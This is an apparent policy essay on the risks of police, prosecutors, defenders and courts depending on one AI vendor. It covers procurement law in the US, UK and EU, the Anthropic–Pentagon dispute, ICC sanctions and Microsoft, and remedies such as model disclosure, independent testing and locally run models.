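Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He argues that a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system leaves the military unsure what it can rely on. This is a good reason to prefer another supplier, but a much weaker one for telling unrelated companies to stop buying from Anthropic.

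Anthropic agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Amodei said that the company had never objected to particular operations, but that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Anthropic was concerned about surveillance partly because the law had not kept up with AI. It told the department it could not "in good conscience" provide the access requested.

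Goodwin and Salem think this was the wrong way to settle the question, whichever side was right. When a US agency makes a regulation, it normally has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments, and Congress debates bills in the open. But the rules for using Claude in surveillance depended on contract terms that Amodei and Michael discussed by email. The public had no part in those talks, and career civil servants, who do much of the work on regulations, had little influence over them. Goodwin and Salem want Congress to pass laws limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government to build more of its own AI.

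Their account of the process is convincing, but they go too far in suggesting that Anthropic's resolve prevented the department from using AI in autonomous weapons. Anthropic could only refuse the use of its own model, and the department had another supplier within hours.

A vendor's terms have much more force when customers cannot go elsewhere. Suppose every office in a state's justice system used one company's models, and the company forbade using them to recommend sentences. The rule might be good, but it would bind judges as firmly as a statute even though nobody had voted for it. The company could also drop the rule under pressure, as Anthropic did with most of its restrictions, and defendants who had benefited from it would have no say.

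### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. On 6 February 2025, US President Donald Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By the end of the year, the United States had also sanctioned two deputy prosecutors and eight judges over the court's investigations into Palestine and Afghanistan. Americans and American companies may not provide services to the sanctioned officials, and anyone who does risks up to 20 years in prison.

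In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. ICC staff told the agency that Microsoft had cancelled the account. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reports that Microsoft said the ICC itself had moved Khan to Proton.

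These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Smith was talking about services to the court, and Microsoft could have kept those running while one official lost his account. Microsoft also acknowledged that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection. But the public still does not know who closed the account, or whether the law required it. Companies that fear penalties may do more than sanctions require, and the customer may never learn who made the decision.

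The sanctions disrupted the International Criminal Court (ICC) but did not stop its work. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info, reports that work in the prosecutor's office slowed for several months while staff tried to understand what the sanctions allowed. Some reportedly lost access to complete case files. The court also backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop providing its services. Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that investigations had continued, but that sanctions on the whole court would bring it to a halt. Trump was reportedly considering such sanctions in September 2025.

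On 31 October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed it was switching from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, an open-source package from a German public company. The switch covers about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). German press reports linked the decision to fear of reprisals from Trump (heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*). Months later the court was still using Microsoft, and it was unclear how far the switch had gone.

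The ICC will still depend on American companies even with new office software. In 2022 it signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract for RelativityOne, a cloud system in which prosecutors review and analyse evidence. Its maker, Relativity, is based in Chicago and works with Microsoft. The prosecutor's central evidence store comes from a company in Boston. A government that wanted to stop a prosecution could do more harm by cutting off these systems than by closing an email account.

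The prosecutor's office had once wanted its own technology. Herman von Hebel, who became the court's registrar, or chief administrator, in 2013, told Justice Info about a struggle over whether the prosecutor would have separate IT services that did not suit the judges and others. At the time, member states refused to let the budget grow, and nobody was discussing which country a supplier came from. Sharing systems saves money, but it can also mean that a measure against the prosecutor affects people who have no part in the dispute. If the defence receives evidence through a system that only the prosecutor pays for, sanctions that close the prosecutor's account could also keep the accused's lawyers from the evidence.

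### When the vendor goes bankrupt

A vendor's bankruptcy can end a service even when no one wants to put pressure on the customer. Under US law, a company that files for bankruptcy to reorganise usually keeps operating while it cuts its debts or looks for a buyer, which gives customers time to find another supplier. If the company has no money to operate, a court-supervised trustee may close it and sell its assets, which could leave customers almost no time to switch.

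If the vendor goes bankrupt, it or its trustee can, with the judge's permission, keep profitable contracts and reject others. Rejection counts as a breach, so a public defender's office could claim damages, but it would usually be an unsecured creditor and might recover little. The office generally can't cancel the contract just because of the bankruptcy, even if the contract says it can. It may therefore have to keep paying while it waits to hear whether the service will continue, and the company can use that uncertainty to ask for a higher price.

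If a vendor rejects a software licence, the law often lets the customer keep using the version they have, though the vendor no longer has to maintain it. This helps an office that runs the software on its own machines, but does little for one that reaches a model over the internet, because the right to use a program has little value if nobody is paying for the servers it runs on.

Stored evidence is a bigger concern. The Stanislaus defender's contract gives her office 90 days to download its files after the agreement ends, but a vendor that has run out of money might be unable to keep such a promise. There is no sign that Axon is in this position. A start-up that sells one product to courts is more likely to fail, but would probably be easier to replace. The sale of a vendor can cause problems even if the service never stops, because the defender might not have trusted the new owner with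 her clients' files.

### The first day without the service

The effect on a court system would depend on what the cut-off reached. If only the AI model disappeared, cameras would still record and lawyers could still open their files:

| Office | What stops on the first day | What staff can do by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Drafting reports from recordings | Write reports from notes, memory and the recording |
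| Prosecution | Evidence summaries, transcripts and draft letters | Read and watch the evidence, starting with suspects in custody |
| Public defence | Searches of video and phone records | Watch the recordings the prosecution relies on, then others if time allows |
| Courts | Summaries, chronologies and draft orders | Read the parties' documents and postpone less urgent hearings |

If the digital evidence platform were also cut off, much of what the last column lists would become impossible. A lawyer can watch 12 hours of video without AI, but not if she can't open the file. A cloud cut-off could also take away the court's calendar and case records, so staff might not know who was due in court that morning.

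Even if staff can do every task by hand, an office may not have enough of them to manage without the software. For example, a public defender's office might receive 40 cases a week, each with 12 hours of video, and use software that reduces the viewing to two hours for each case. Without the software, the office would need another 400 hours a week, or ten more people working full-time. Without extra staff, it would be 2,400 hours behind after six weeks. Its lawyers could instead watch only the two hours of each case they think most important, but they would have to choose those hours without knowing what was in the other ten.

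An office can also lose work in progress. If a lawyer's notes and half-finished chronologies existed only inside the service, she would have to start again. An office that has replaced its transcribers with software cannot rehire them immediately.

The US military avoided an immediate loss of service because it had six months' notice and its own installed copies of Claude. Most justice offices use models over the internet, so the vendor could cut them off at once. An office with an open-weight model on its own machines could fall back on that model.

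### A cut-off aimed at one side

A cut-off that affects only one office could distort a trial more than one that affects everyone. Trump's February 2026 order covered federal agencies, including the Justice Department, but not private defence lawyers. If federal prosecutors had been using Claude to prepare a case, they would have lost access to it that day, while opposing private lawyers could have kept using it.

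The prosecutors would probably ask for more time. US federal law normally requires a trial to begin within 70 days of the charge or the defendant's first appearance, whichever is later. A judge can allow a delay in the interests of justice, but not because the government's lawyers failed to prepare diligently. No court seems to have decided whether relying on one AI vendor counts as such a failure. If it does, the judge might have to dismiss the case. Otherwise, the defendant might spend the extra weeks in jail because of a dispute between the government and the vendor.

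A cut-off aimed at the defence would raise the problem of equality of arms. The judge could postpone the trial, pay for extra staff or order the prosecution to share its transcripts. Each remedy has a drawback for the defendant. A postponement can mean more time in jail, and a shared transcript may contain the errors the defender was looking for. The judge also has to know about the problem, and a defender whose service had slowed down or begun to refuse certain questions might not realise that someone had restricted it.

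Judges can be targets themselves, as the sanctions on ICC judges show. A US court is better protected from the president than a federal agency is, because the judiciary manages its own budget and can sign its own contracts. But the 2025 offer of Claude to the judiciary came through GSA, an executive agency that withdrew Claude from its own platform within hours of Trump's order. A judge using a service bought this way might have to rule on an order that would cut it off. No US court is known to have lost Claude because of the dispute, and there is no public evidence that an ICC judge has changed a ruling because of the sanctions.

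## What procurement law requires and where it stops

An office can best guard against a cut-off before it signs a contract, while several suppliers still want its business. Procurement law, which governs how public bodies buy goods and services, exists partly to make offices use that chance. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, a public body must normally let companies compete for a large contract and can skip competition only for certain reasons. Newer rules address AI and cloud lock-in directly. But almost all of this law applies to one buyer and one contract at a time, while single-vendor dependence involves several buyers and several contracts.

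### The duty to compete and its exceptions

US federal agencies must follow the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which requires "full and open competition", meaning that any capable company may bid. The Act has seven exceptions, including urgency and national security. The one that matters most for software applies when only one company can meet the agency's need. An agency must normally give a written justification for using it, and poor planning is not an acceptable reason, so an agency that waits until five weeks before its licences expire, as the agriculture department did in 2021, cannot cite the lack of time. States and counties have their own procurement laws, most of which contain a similar exception.

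The EU's 2014 procurement directive and the UK's Procurement Act 2023 impose much the same duty, with comparable exceptions:

| | When only one supplier can do the work | When a buyer wants more from its current supplier |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | No other company's product or service would meet the need | For major systems or highly specialised equipment, if changing supplier would cause unacceptable delay or duplicate costs that competition would not recover |
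| EU | Technical reasons or exclusive rights leave one supplier, no reasonable alternative exists, and the buyer has not artificially narrowed its requirements | For extra supplies, if a change would cause incompatibility or disproportionate technical difficulties, normally for up to three years |
| UK | Technical reasons or exclusive rights leave one supplier, and no reasonable alternative exists | If a change would bring in different or incompatible products and cause disproportionate technical difficulties |

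All three systems therefore accept some switching costs as a reason not to hold a competition. The American test resembles the earlier calculation, in which moving to a rival cost $7 million and the contract lasted three years. The agency would recover that cost only if the rival charged at least $2.33 million a year less. If no rival would charge that much less, the agency could argue that a competition would waste money. An ordinary chatbot is unlikely to count as highly specialised equipment, but an evidence platform might. Even if staying with the vendor saves money over the next three years, it could cost the agency more in the long run, because each renewal adds data and habits that make a later move more expensive.

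Very small purchases are largely exempt from the duty to seek competing offers. In August 2025, when US agencies were first offered ChatGPT and Claude for $1, an agency could generally spend up to $10,000 without seeking competing quotes, so it could take either product without comparing it with anything else. Buyers may not split a large purchase to stay below such a limit, but a one-year contract for $1 with no promise to renew is a small purchase, even if hundreds of staff come to rely on it.

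### How one supplier becomes the only supplier

Suppose a police force invites bids for body cameras and storage and picks one of the five companies that reply. Two years later the prosecutor needs to receive the recordings, and she accurately claims that no other supplier can connect her office to them. A year after that, the public defender makes the same claim, also accurately. The company then releases an AI tool that works inside its platform, where no rival's tool can run. Three offices now depend on the company, and it has had to compete only once.

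Whether a buyer can skip competition depends largely on how it describes what it needs. There may be only one supplier that can give a defender's office access to recordings on the police's platform, but many sell tools that could summarise those recordings, provided the office can download the files first. An office could buy access without competition and invite bids for the AI separately, but the Stanislaus County defender bought both from Axon in a single sole-source award. Buying them together is more convenient because nobody has to move files between products, but it extends the sole-source exception, which was justified for access, to AI work that other companies could do.

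Security approval can also reduce the number of eligible suppliers. In June 2026 GAO reported that officials at 11 of 24 federal agencies had been unable to buy some cloud services, or had faced long delays, because a vendor could not or would not go through the FedRAMP security review. The housing department began a purchase with an approved vendor, which then gave up its approval because keeping it cost too much, so the department had to start again. Two small businesses had spent between $367,000 and $3 million upgrading their infrastructure for the review. NASA officials said approved services made up less than 1% of those on the market. That figure exaggerates the shortage, because the approved list includes many of the major services, but the review still appears to favour large companies.

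European law is stricter about lock-in that a buyer has brought on itself. In 1992 the Czech finance ministry hired IBM to create an information system for tax administration. In 2016 the tax authority gave IBM's Czech company a maintenance contract without competition, on the ground that IBM held exclusive rights in the software. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a buyer cannot rely on such rights to avoid competition if it is responsible for the exclusivity. National courts must consider what the buyer did both when it signed the first contract and afterwards. A public body that had a realistic chance to end the exclusivity and did not take it may therefore lose the right to award a contract without competition.

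This is a strong rule against neglect, but it would probably not help much when a police force's purchase limits other offices' choice of vendor. A public defender who needs files from the police's platform did not create the exclusivity, so she could still use the exception.

### Britain's uncompeted AI contracts

UK public bodies have signed more than 280 AI contracts, worth over £500 million in total, without competition since Labour came to power in July 2024, according to Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026). Another 42 contracts had only limited competition. Sell to State, a company that gathers information on public contracts, compiled the figures, and Good Law Project, which campaigns and brings legal cases, published them in November.

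The law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the data. Most of those were presumably small. A local council, for example, can spend up to £207,720 before the full duty to compete applies. If every exempt contract was below that level, together they were worth at most about £40 million, and most of the £500 million went on contracts for which the buyer needed a legal exception. The highest threshold, £5,193,000, is for works, which in procurement law means construction, so it would rarely apply to software, although Good Law Project cites it as a reason that contracts worth millions can avoid competition.

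Good Law Project calls the count conservative because it leaves out purchases under long-term agreements with pre-approved suppliers. Some of those purchases involve competition, though, since suppliers usually compete to join the agreement and buyers may then ask several of them for bids. Sell to State also found contracts by searching for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT", so it missed Palantir's £240 million deal with the Ministry of Defence, which was also awarded without competition.

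The method also picks up contracts that are hardly about AI. The largest contract in the data is a Cabinet Office deal for the consultancies KPMG and Ernst and Young to train civil servants in subjects that include AI, leadership and management. The £500 million is therefore a rough guide to how often public bodies buy without competition, but it does not reliably measure their spending on AI. Good Law Project gives no separate figures for police, prosecutors or courts. A contract awarded without competition does not necessarily indicate lock-in, because the buyer may be trying a supplier for the first time.

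### American rules on leaving an AI vendor

In memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office warned agencies against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". The memorandum applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from 30 September 2025, and to renewals of older ones. The one-dollar offers came out a few weeks before that date.

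Agencies must include terms in their AI contracts that protect them against lock-in. M-25-22 lists "data and model portability", help from the vendor in passing on knowledge, clear prices and licences, and "rights to code and models produced in performance of a contract". That last item covers only what the vendor builds for the agency, so it would not give an agency that leaves Anthropic a copy of Claude, or make the agency's prompts work equally well with Gemini. The memorandum also says that protections "can vary", so a contract with weak terms might still comply.

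Vought wants contracts to "permanently prohibit" vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. The Stanislaus public defender's contract with Axon allows such use by default.

An agency that decides not to extend a contract should immediately agree with the vendor on how it will transfer its data, in what format, and when its access will end. Negotiating these terms at the end of a contract is risky because the vendor can no longer hope for a renewal. The agency is in a much better position if the contract already settles them.

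M-25-22 also requires an agency that evaluates a product independently to use its own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see. Vendors must give the agency enough access and time for the evaluation. The memorandum encourages agencies to require by contract that a new version meet performance standards before release, and that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. These terms could limit the damage from an update like the one that made ChatGPT too eager to please. A contract must not stop an agency from sharing test results internally, but the memorandum gives defendants no right to see them.

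The memorandum exempts AI in national security systems and in common commercial products with substantial non-AI uses, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. It would probably still apply to word-processing software that people use mainly for its AI. A police evidence platform is too specialised for the exemption, but it is less clear whether Microsoft's office software with Copilot built in would qualify.

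A later GSA contract clause is clearer on this point. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers document and productivity tools if a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's agreements.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the clause that lets the government "suspend use of the LLM at any time". An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. The vendor must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate. However, the right to suspend a model is useful only to an agency that can do its work without it, and a vendor cannot report a fault it has not noticed.

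The June draft also gave the government ownership of its data and of custom developments, according to PubKGroup. Will's article on the final clause does not mention the format in which vendors must return that data, which an agency would need to know before moving to a rival vendor. Under the final text, vendors keep material they already had or developed independently of the contract.

If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke its terms, the vendor may have to pay some of the cost of taking the system out of service. The clause caps this at 25% of the order's value, so on a $4 million order the agency could recover up to $1 million. An agency that leaves because a rival is cheaper or makes fewer mistakes would have to pay the whole cost itself.

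### Rules that can change quickly

The memorandum and the clause are both easier to undo than a statute. M-25-22 replaced a Biden administration memorandum that was about six months old. GSA issued its clause as a class deviation, which is a departure from its own regulations, and it can withdraw the deviation. Will reports that formal rulemaking is still to come.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, is also changing. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to cut it back to provisions that statutes require or that are needed for sound purchasing. Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* explains that agencies first received interim versions of each part and that the permanent rules are now going through public comment.

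The proposed rules would still require agencies to open contracts to competition, but would change who can approve exceptions. A contracting officer at the Defense Department, NASA or the Coast Guard could approve a sole-source award of up to $10 million, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. At other agencies, including the Justice Department, the limit would be $900,000. Officials would still have to justify the award, but fewer people would review the justification for a mid-sized defence contract.

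GAO found that the overhaul had left the regulation out of date on cloud services. The regulation still does not define cloud computing, and its definition of information technology dates from 2004. GAO suggested that Congress require new definitions. These would make contracts clearer but would not by themselves make it easier to leave a cloud provider.

Officials at 11 of the 24 agencies also told GAO that they had difficulty using several cloud companies, and seven agencies wanted more guidance. The labour department said that some code can move between clouds, but that the underlying technology, security and pricing are usually specific to one vendor. The personnel office had trouble finding staff who knew more than one cloud. Commerce officials proposed a government-wide requirement that new cloud services work with one another.

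GAO recommended that the CIO Council, which brings together agencies' chief information officers, do more to get agencies that already use several clouds to share what has worked. The council did not comment. More guidance would help an agency that has already decided to use several vendors, but the recommendation would not require any agency to do so.

### Contractors with conflicting interests

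US procurement law also covers organizational conflicts of interest, in which a contractor's other business may bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. A 1995 GAO decision, *Aetna Government Health Plans*, described three categories that agencies and courts still use: unequal access to information, biased ground rules and impaired objectivity. A vendor that serves both police and public defenders can be checked for all three.

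A contractor has unequal access to information if its work for the government gives it non-public information that would help it win another contract. For example, a vendor that runs a public defender's platform might learn how many hours of video each lawyer reviews and use this to price its next bid. Even that may not count, because GAO usually treats what a company learns by doing a job as a normal advantage. A leak of the defender's trial strategy to the prosecutor would be far more serious, but the rule doesn't cover it because it protects companies that compete for contracts.

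Biased ground rules arise when a contractor helps write the requirements for a contract that it then tries to win. An example would be a vendor that helped a sheriff draft a county-wide standard for sharing evidence, then bid to supply the public defender under that standard. The term would not cover a sheriff buying the vendor's platform and other offices following, although they might end up equally dependent. Counties that spend federal grants must exclude a company from bidding on a specification it drafted. UK and EU law also restricts suppliers that gain an unfair advantage by helping to prepare a purchase.

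Impaired objectivity, where a contractor would have to judge its own work or products, is the conflict closest to the problem of the independent check. A defender who uses Axon's Brief One to look for weaknesses in a report that Axon's Draft One helped write is relying on one Axon product to check another's output. If a federal agency hired a consultant to evaluate the consultant's own software, its contracting officer would have to address the conflict. The rule developed mainly for contractors who give advice or evaluate others' work, so it is less clear that it covers software that summarises a file.

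The remedy also depends on the kind of conflict. A barrier between two teams in a company can protect confidential information, but GAO has held that it does little for impaired objectivity, because the company as a whole still gains from a favourable evaluation. Someone outside the company has to do the evaluation unless the agency waives the conflict. The same reasoning would favour a defender's office using a different vendor's tool to check AI-written police reports. But these federal rules do not bind the office, and they do not require whoever buys for the defender to find out what the police have bought.

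### Europe's rules on switching and high-risk AI

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to leave. A provider cannot demand more than two months' notice. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Public bodies have the same rights, and the Act's definition of a cloud service probably covers most AI that offices use over the internet.

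Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge a customer no more than the provider's own costs for a switch. After that date, it may not charge for switching at all, including for moving the data out. The customer will still have to pay to retrain staff and retest prompts.

Under the Data Act, providers of finished software, such as an evidence platform, must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common, machine-readable format. The Stanislaus defender has no such guarantee from Axon. Services built largely for one customer are exempt from some of the Act's requirements, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing further requirements for such services under older contracts. Many software systems used in justice are custom-built, so these exemptions could matter a great deal.

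The right to switch belongs to each customer separately. A defender in an EU country could move her own files to a new platform in a few months. If the police stayed with the old one, new recordings would keep arriving there, and she would still need an account.

The EU's AI Act deals with the quality of AI systems and classes several justice uses as high-risk. For police and prosecutors, these include judging the reliability of evidence and assessing the risk that someone will offend. For courts, they include helping a judge research and interpret facts and law, but not purely administrative tasks. The list does not clearly cover tools that draft police reports from recordings, or defence lawyers' own tools.

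Vendors of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for justice uses, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, vendors will generally assess their own police and court systems without an outside assessor. Public bodies will have to consider a system's effects on people's rights before they use it.

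A system can meet all these requirements and still be the only one that the police, the prosecutor and the court use. The Act creates a register of high-risk systems, with a non-public section for law enforcement. Officials with access to both sections could compare the suppliers that police and courts use, although the Act does not require them to.

### Who looks at the whole justice system

M-25-22, the White House memo that directs agencies to avoid vendor lock-in, covers only some of the offices in a US federal criminal case. It applies to the executive branch, so it covers the Justice Department's prosecutors and most of the FBI's purchases, but not federal judges or federal public defenders. They belong to the judicial branch, which has its own purchasing rules.

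The memorandum also does not cover state and county offices, which handle most American criminal cases. These offices can buy some products through GSA's contracts, and their orders generally include most of the contract's terms. It is unclear whether a clause that protects the federal government's data would also protect a county's, and the county itself would have to enforce the clause.

Without federal rules, a county relies on state law and its own contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These figures probably make the contracts look weaker than they are, because 2.4% of a 40-provision contract is about one provision, and one well-written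 provision may be enough. The analysis is better evidence of what most provisions cover than of how many contracts lack protection.

Many smaller governments also use cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs a competition and others adopt the resulting contract. This saves money and lets a small county use terms it could not have negotiated alone. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that it can commit many places to the same terms. If those terms do too little to help a buyer leave the vendor, every county that adopts the contract has the same problem.

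Better competition would not necessarily prevent single-vendor dependence. Suppose the police, the prosecutor, the defender and the court each hold a fair competition, and the same company offers the best product every time. Each office has followed the law and may have chosen well for itself, and each contract could have excellent terms on portability. All four would still use the same company's models and be exposed to those models' mistakes.

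If one company always wins, US law lets a federal agency exclude it from a particular competition to keep other suppliers in business. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) gives the example of a single manufacturer that wins every contract for tanks. The agency has to justify the exclusion by its own interests, such as lower prices or a reliable supply. Giving a public defender a different supplier from the prosecutor's is a different aim, and it is not obvious that this power could be used for it.

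In *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, Eyre proposes that agencies planning a major contract assess whether it would lead to lock-in or strengthen a dominant company, and that they use several cloud providers. He recognises that a term in one contract binds only the company that wins it, but thinks such terms could become standard if every bidder had to accept them. His main concern is competition between AI companies, so an agency could follow his advice without checking which vendor its opponents in court use.

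Financial regulation shows that regulators can examine dependence across a whole sector. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must consider whether they rely too heavily on one technology supplier. Regulators also collect information from all these firms to identify the suppliers on which the sector depends. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and put them under direct supervision. The aim is to prevent one supplier's failure from spreading through the financial system. Regulators of a justice system would also have to consider whether opposing offices make the same mistakes, which bank regulators do not need to ask.

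None of the procurement and AI rules described here requires a similar review of a justice system. A justice ministry or state technology office may choose to do one, particularly if it buys for several offices. In many American counties, an elected board already approves the contracts of the sheriff, the prosecutor and the public defender. The board could compare the three suppliers before voting, but the usual sole-source test only requires it to decide whether another company could do the work.

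## Ways to keep an independent check, and what they cost

A county board that finds its sheriff, prosecutor and public defender all using one company's AI models can buy from different companies, find out which model each product runs on, keep its data in a format that other software can open, or make sure staff can work without the software. These remedies protect against different risks and all cost money, so an office with little money has to choose among them.

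### Three vendors, two models

When opposing offices use different vendors, their tools make fewer of the same mistakes, no company holds both sides' files, and if one company fails, the office using the other can keep working. However, the offices get a smaller discount, need a second security review and spend more time moving files between products. The arrangement can also fail in a way that nobody could detect from the contracts.

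Suppose the police and prosecutors use company A's products, defenders use company B's, and the court uses company C's. A and C each trained their own model, but B's product runs on A's model.

| Check | As bought | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor reviews a police report that A's product drafted | Same company and same model, so independent only if the prosecutor goes back to the recording | Prosecutor listens to the passages on which the charge depends |
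| Defender reviews the prosecution's evidence | Looks independent because B is a different company, but B's product will tend to miss what A's missed | B's product runs on a model from neither A nor C |
| Court reviews both sides' arguments | Different model, but it takes in A's mistakes if it reads only the parties' summaries | C's product works from the recordings and original documents |
| Defender reviews the court's summary | Different company and different model | No change needed |

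Using B gives the defender some protection even before the repair, because A does not store her files. But her text probably still passes through A's machines, under privacy terms she has no say in. IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, explains that a branded AI tool typically sends the user's document to a model provider under privacy terms the two companies have negotiated.

The court's separate model also helps less often than the table suggests. *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data* (Cozier, 2026) notes that more than 90% of US criminal cases end in plea bargains, where a judge may never examine the evidence closely. In those cases, the defender's review is usually the last serious review of the evidence.

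Suppose police reports contain 1,000 mistakes, and the prosecutor's and defender's tools each miss 100 of them. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6 when they share a model and 0.4 when they don't, as in the earlier example, about 64 mistakes get past both tools as bought, and about 46 after B changes its model. The defender could get almost the same benefit without that change by checking the recording herself in a quarter of her cases. If she catches nine in ten of the mistakes both tools missed in those cases, about 50 remain. Doing both would leave about 36. Changing the model probably helps more than these figures show, because otherwise A's model is checking reports that it wrote.

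Something close to this example may already exist. Axon's Draft One used OpenAI's GPT-4 when the ACLU (2024) reviewed it. According to Reynolds's early 2024 article *Locked in*, MirandaAI, which the start-up JusticeText sells to public defenders, also ran on OpenAI's technology when 50 defender offices tested it. Learned Hand, the start-up with a tool for judges, combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. All three products could therefore depend at least partly on OpenAI. But there appears to be no county where all three are used in the same criminal cases, and JusticeText may have changed its model since 2024.

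### Naming the model

Nobody can make this repair without knowing that B runs on A's model. Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, since the vendor already has the information. Harvey sells AI to lawyers, and its public *Subprocessor List* (2025) names Microsoft, OpenAI and Google as its AI providers. Harvey also posted a preview of changes due in April 2026, so customers could learn about a new provider in advance.

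A list of companies is not quite enough. Harvey's list gives each provider's purpose and location but not which model handles which task, and a product that switches among several models might use one for a defender's video search and another for her draft motions. A contract could require the vendor to name the model behind each feature and give notice before changing it. Someone also has to compare the lists for opposing offices. Otherwise, B could move to C's model and nobody would notice that the defender had lost her independent check on the court.

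Disclosure between offices matters too. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts, which are both testing Learned Hand, require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, according to LAist. If a judge edits an AI draft into a ruling, the defender might not know to ask about the model.

### Testing on cases the vendor has not seen

An outside tester can measure how often two products miss the same mistake by running both on cases that the vendors have never seen and that contain errors the tester already knows about. Even a complete list of models can't show this. Repeating the test after each update could also reveal a change in a model's behaviour.

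Most of the cost is in preparing the cases. If a lawyer needed five hours to check each of 200 recordings, at $100 an hour, the set would cost $100,000. That is a lot for one county, but 50 counties sharing it would pay $2,000 each. The set has to be large enough to give a precise result. If a tool misses 10% of errors, a test with 100 errors could easily put the figure between 4% and 16%. With 1,000 errors, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%.

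The test cases should also represent the people the courts deal with. Cozier recounts the case of Warren Demesme, who told police, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". A judge found this "ambiguous and equivocal" and ruled that it did not require the police to end the interview. A test of clear speech in standard English would not show whether a transcription tool could handle "dog" as a form of address.

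A Los Angeles court spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests Learned Hand's tool on motions judges have already decided. That is safer than testing it on live cases, which the contract also allows. But it is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the earlier judge may have been wrong, and a published decision may have been in the model's training data. Learned Hand says it tests for bias and accuracy but has not published its results. The court plans to evaluate the tool every quarter but would not describe its criteria in detail. Public defenders and prosecutors would need those details to judge whether the evaluation was any good.

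Held-back cases are much less useful for detecting a secret loyalty that affects only a few people. They also lose their value if the vendor keeps copies, so the tester may need to replace some after each round of testing.

### Data that can move and keys the office controls

Open data formats make it cheaper to leave a vendor, because another company's software can read the files without converting them. A defender could keep her recordings in a common video format and her transcripts as text with time codes. She would lose conveniences such as a transcript that jumps to the right moment in the video, unless the new product could rebuild the link. New evidence would also still arrive through the police platform. To avoid relying on that platform, she needs a standing right to receive files automatically in her own system, and the police have to agree to this when they choose their platform.

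Encryption keys held by the customer address a different risk, that the vendor or its cloud host will read the files. If only the defender has the key, an employee of either company who opens her storage cannot read the files. But an AI model normally has to work on readable text, so the office must decrypt a file before an outside company's model can summarise it. The key therefore protects stored files much better than files the model is processing. Managing keys also takes skill, and an office that loses its only key loses the evidence. Even with encryption, the vendor can still close the account.

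### Models on the office's own machines

An open-weight model running on a public defender office's own machines solves more of these problems than any other technical remedy. The files stay in the office, the model changes only when the office changes it, and nobody outside can switch it off. Cozier proposes such a system for public defenders. It would mark searches, arrests and rights warnings in body camera footage, and never train on client information. Her essay describes a design, so it isn't evidence of how well the system would work.

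Staff may cost more than the machines. If a server costs $60,000 and lasts four years, and an office needs half the time of an engineer who costs $140,000 a year, the total is $85,000 a year, of which $70,000 is for the engineer. The Stanislaus defender's office, with 71 people, would pay about $1,200 per person, less than the roughly $1,800 per person it pays Axon, though Axon's price also covers storage and much else. An office of ten would pay $8,500 per person. Small offices would therefore do better to share a system, provided each kept its files separate. Cozier suggests a non-profit model because JusticeText has often been too expensive for statewide offices.

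A local model can still make the same mistakes as the prosecutor's. If both offices download the same open-weight model, they share its blind spots and any flaws or hidden behaviour in the published version, even though they run it on separate machines. Cozier also worries that lawyers may gradually defer to the software on what counts as relevant evidence, which could happen just as easily with a local model.

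### Practising without the vendor

Rehearsing a switch to another vendor can show an office what it depends on before something breaks. A defender's office could export ten closed cases, open them in another product and time how long staff take to find the important evidence. Bright and colleagues recommend that military departments practise moving their systems every quarter, after at least 18 months of preparation. That would be too much for a county office, but an annual exercise of a day or two would probably expose the worst problems, such as notes that won't export. A test on ten cases can miss problems that appear only with ten thousand, and a vendor may be more helpful during a rehearsal than during a dispute.

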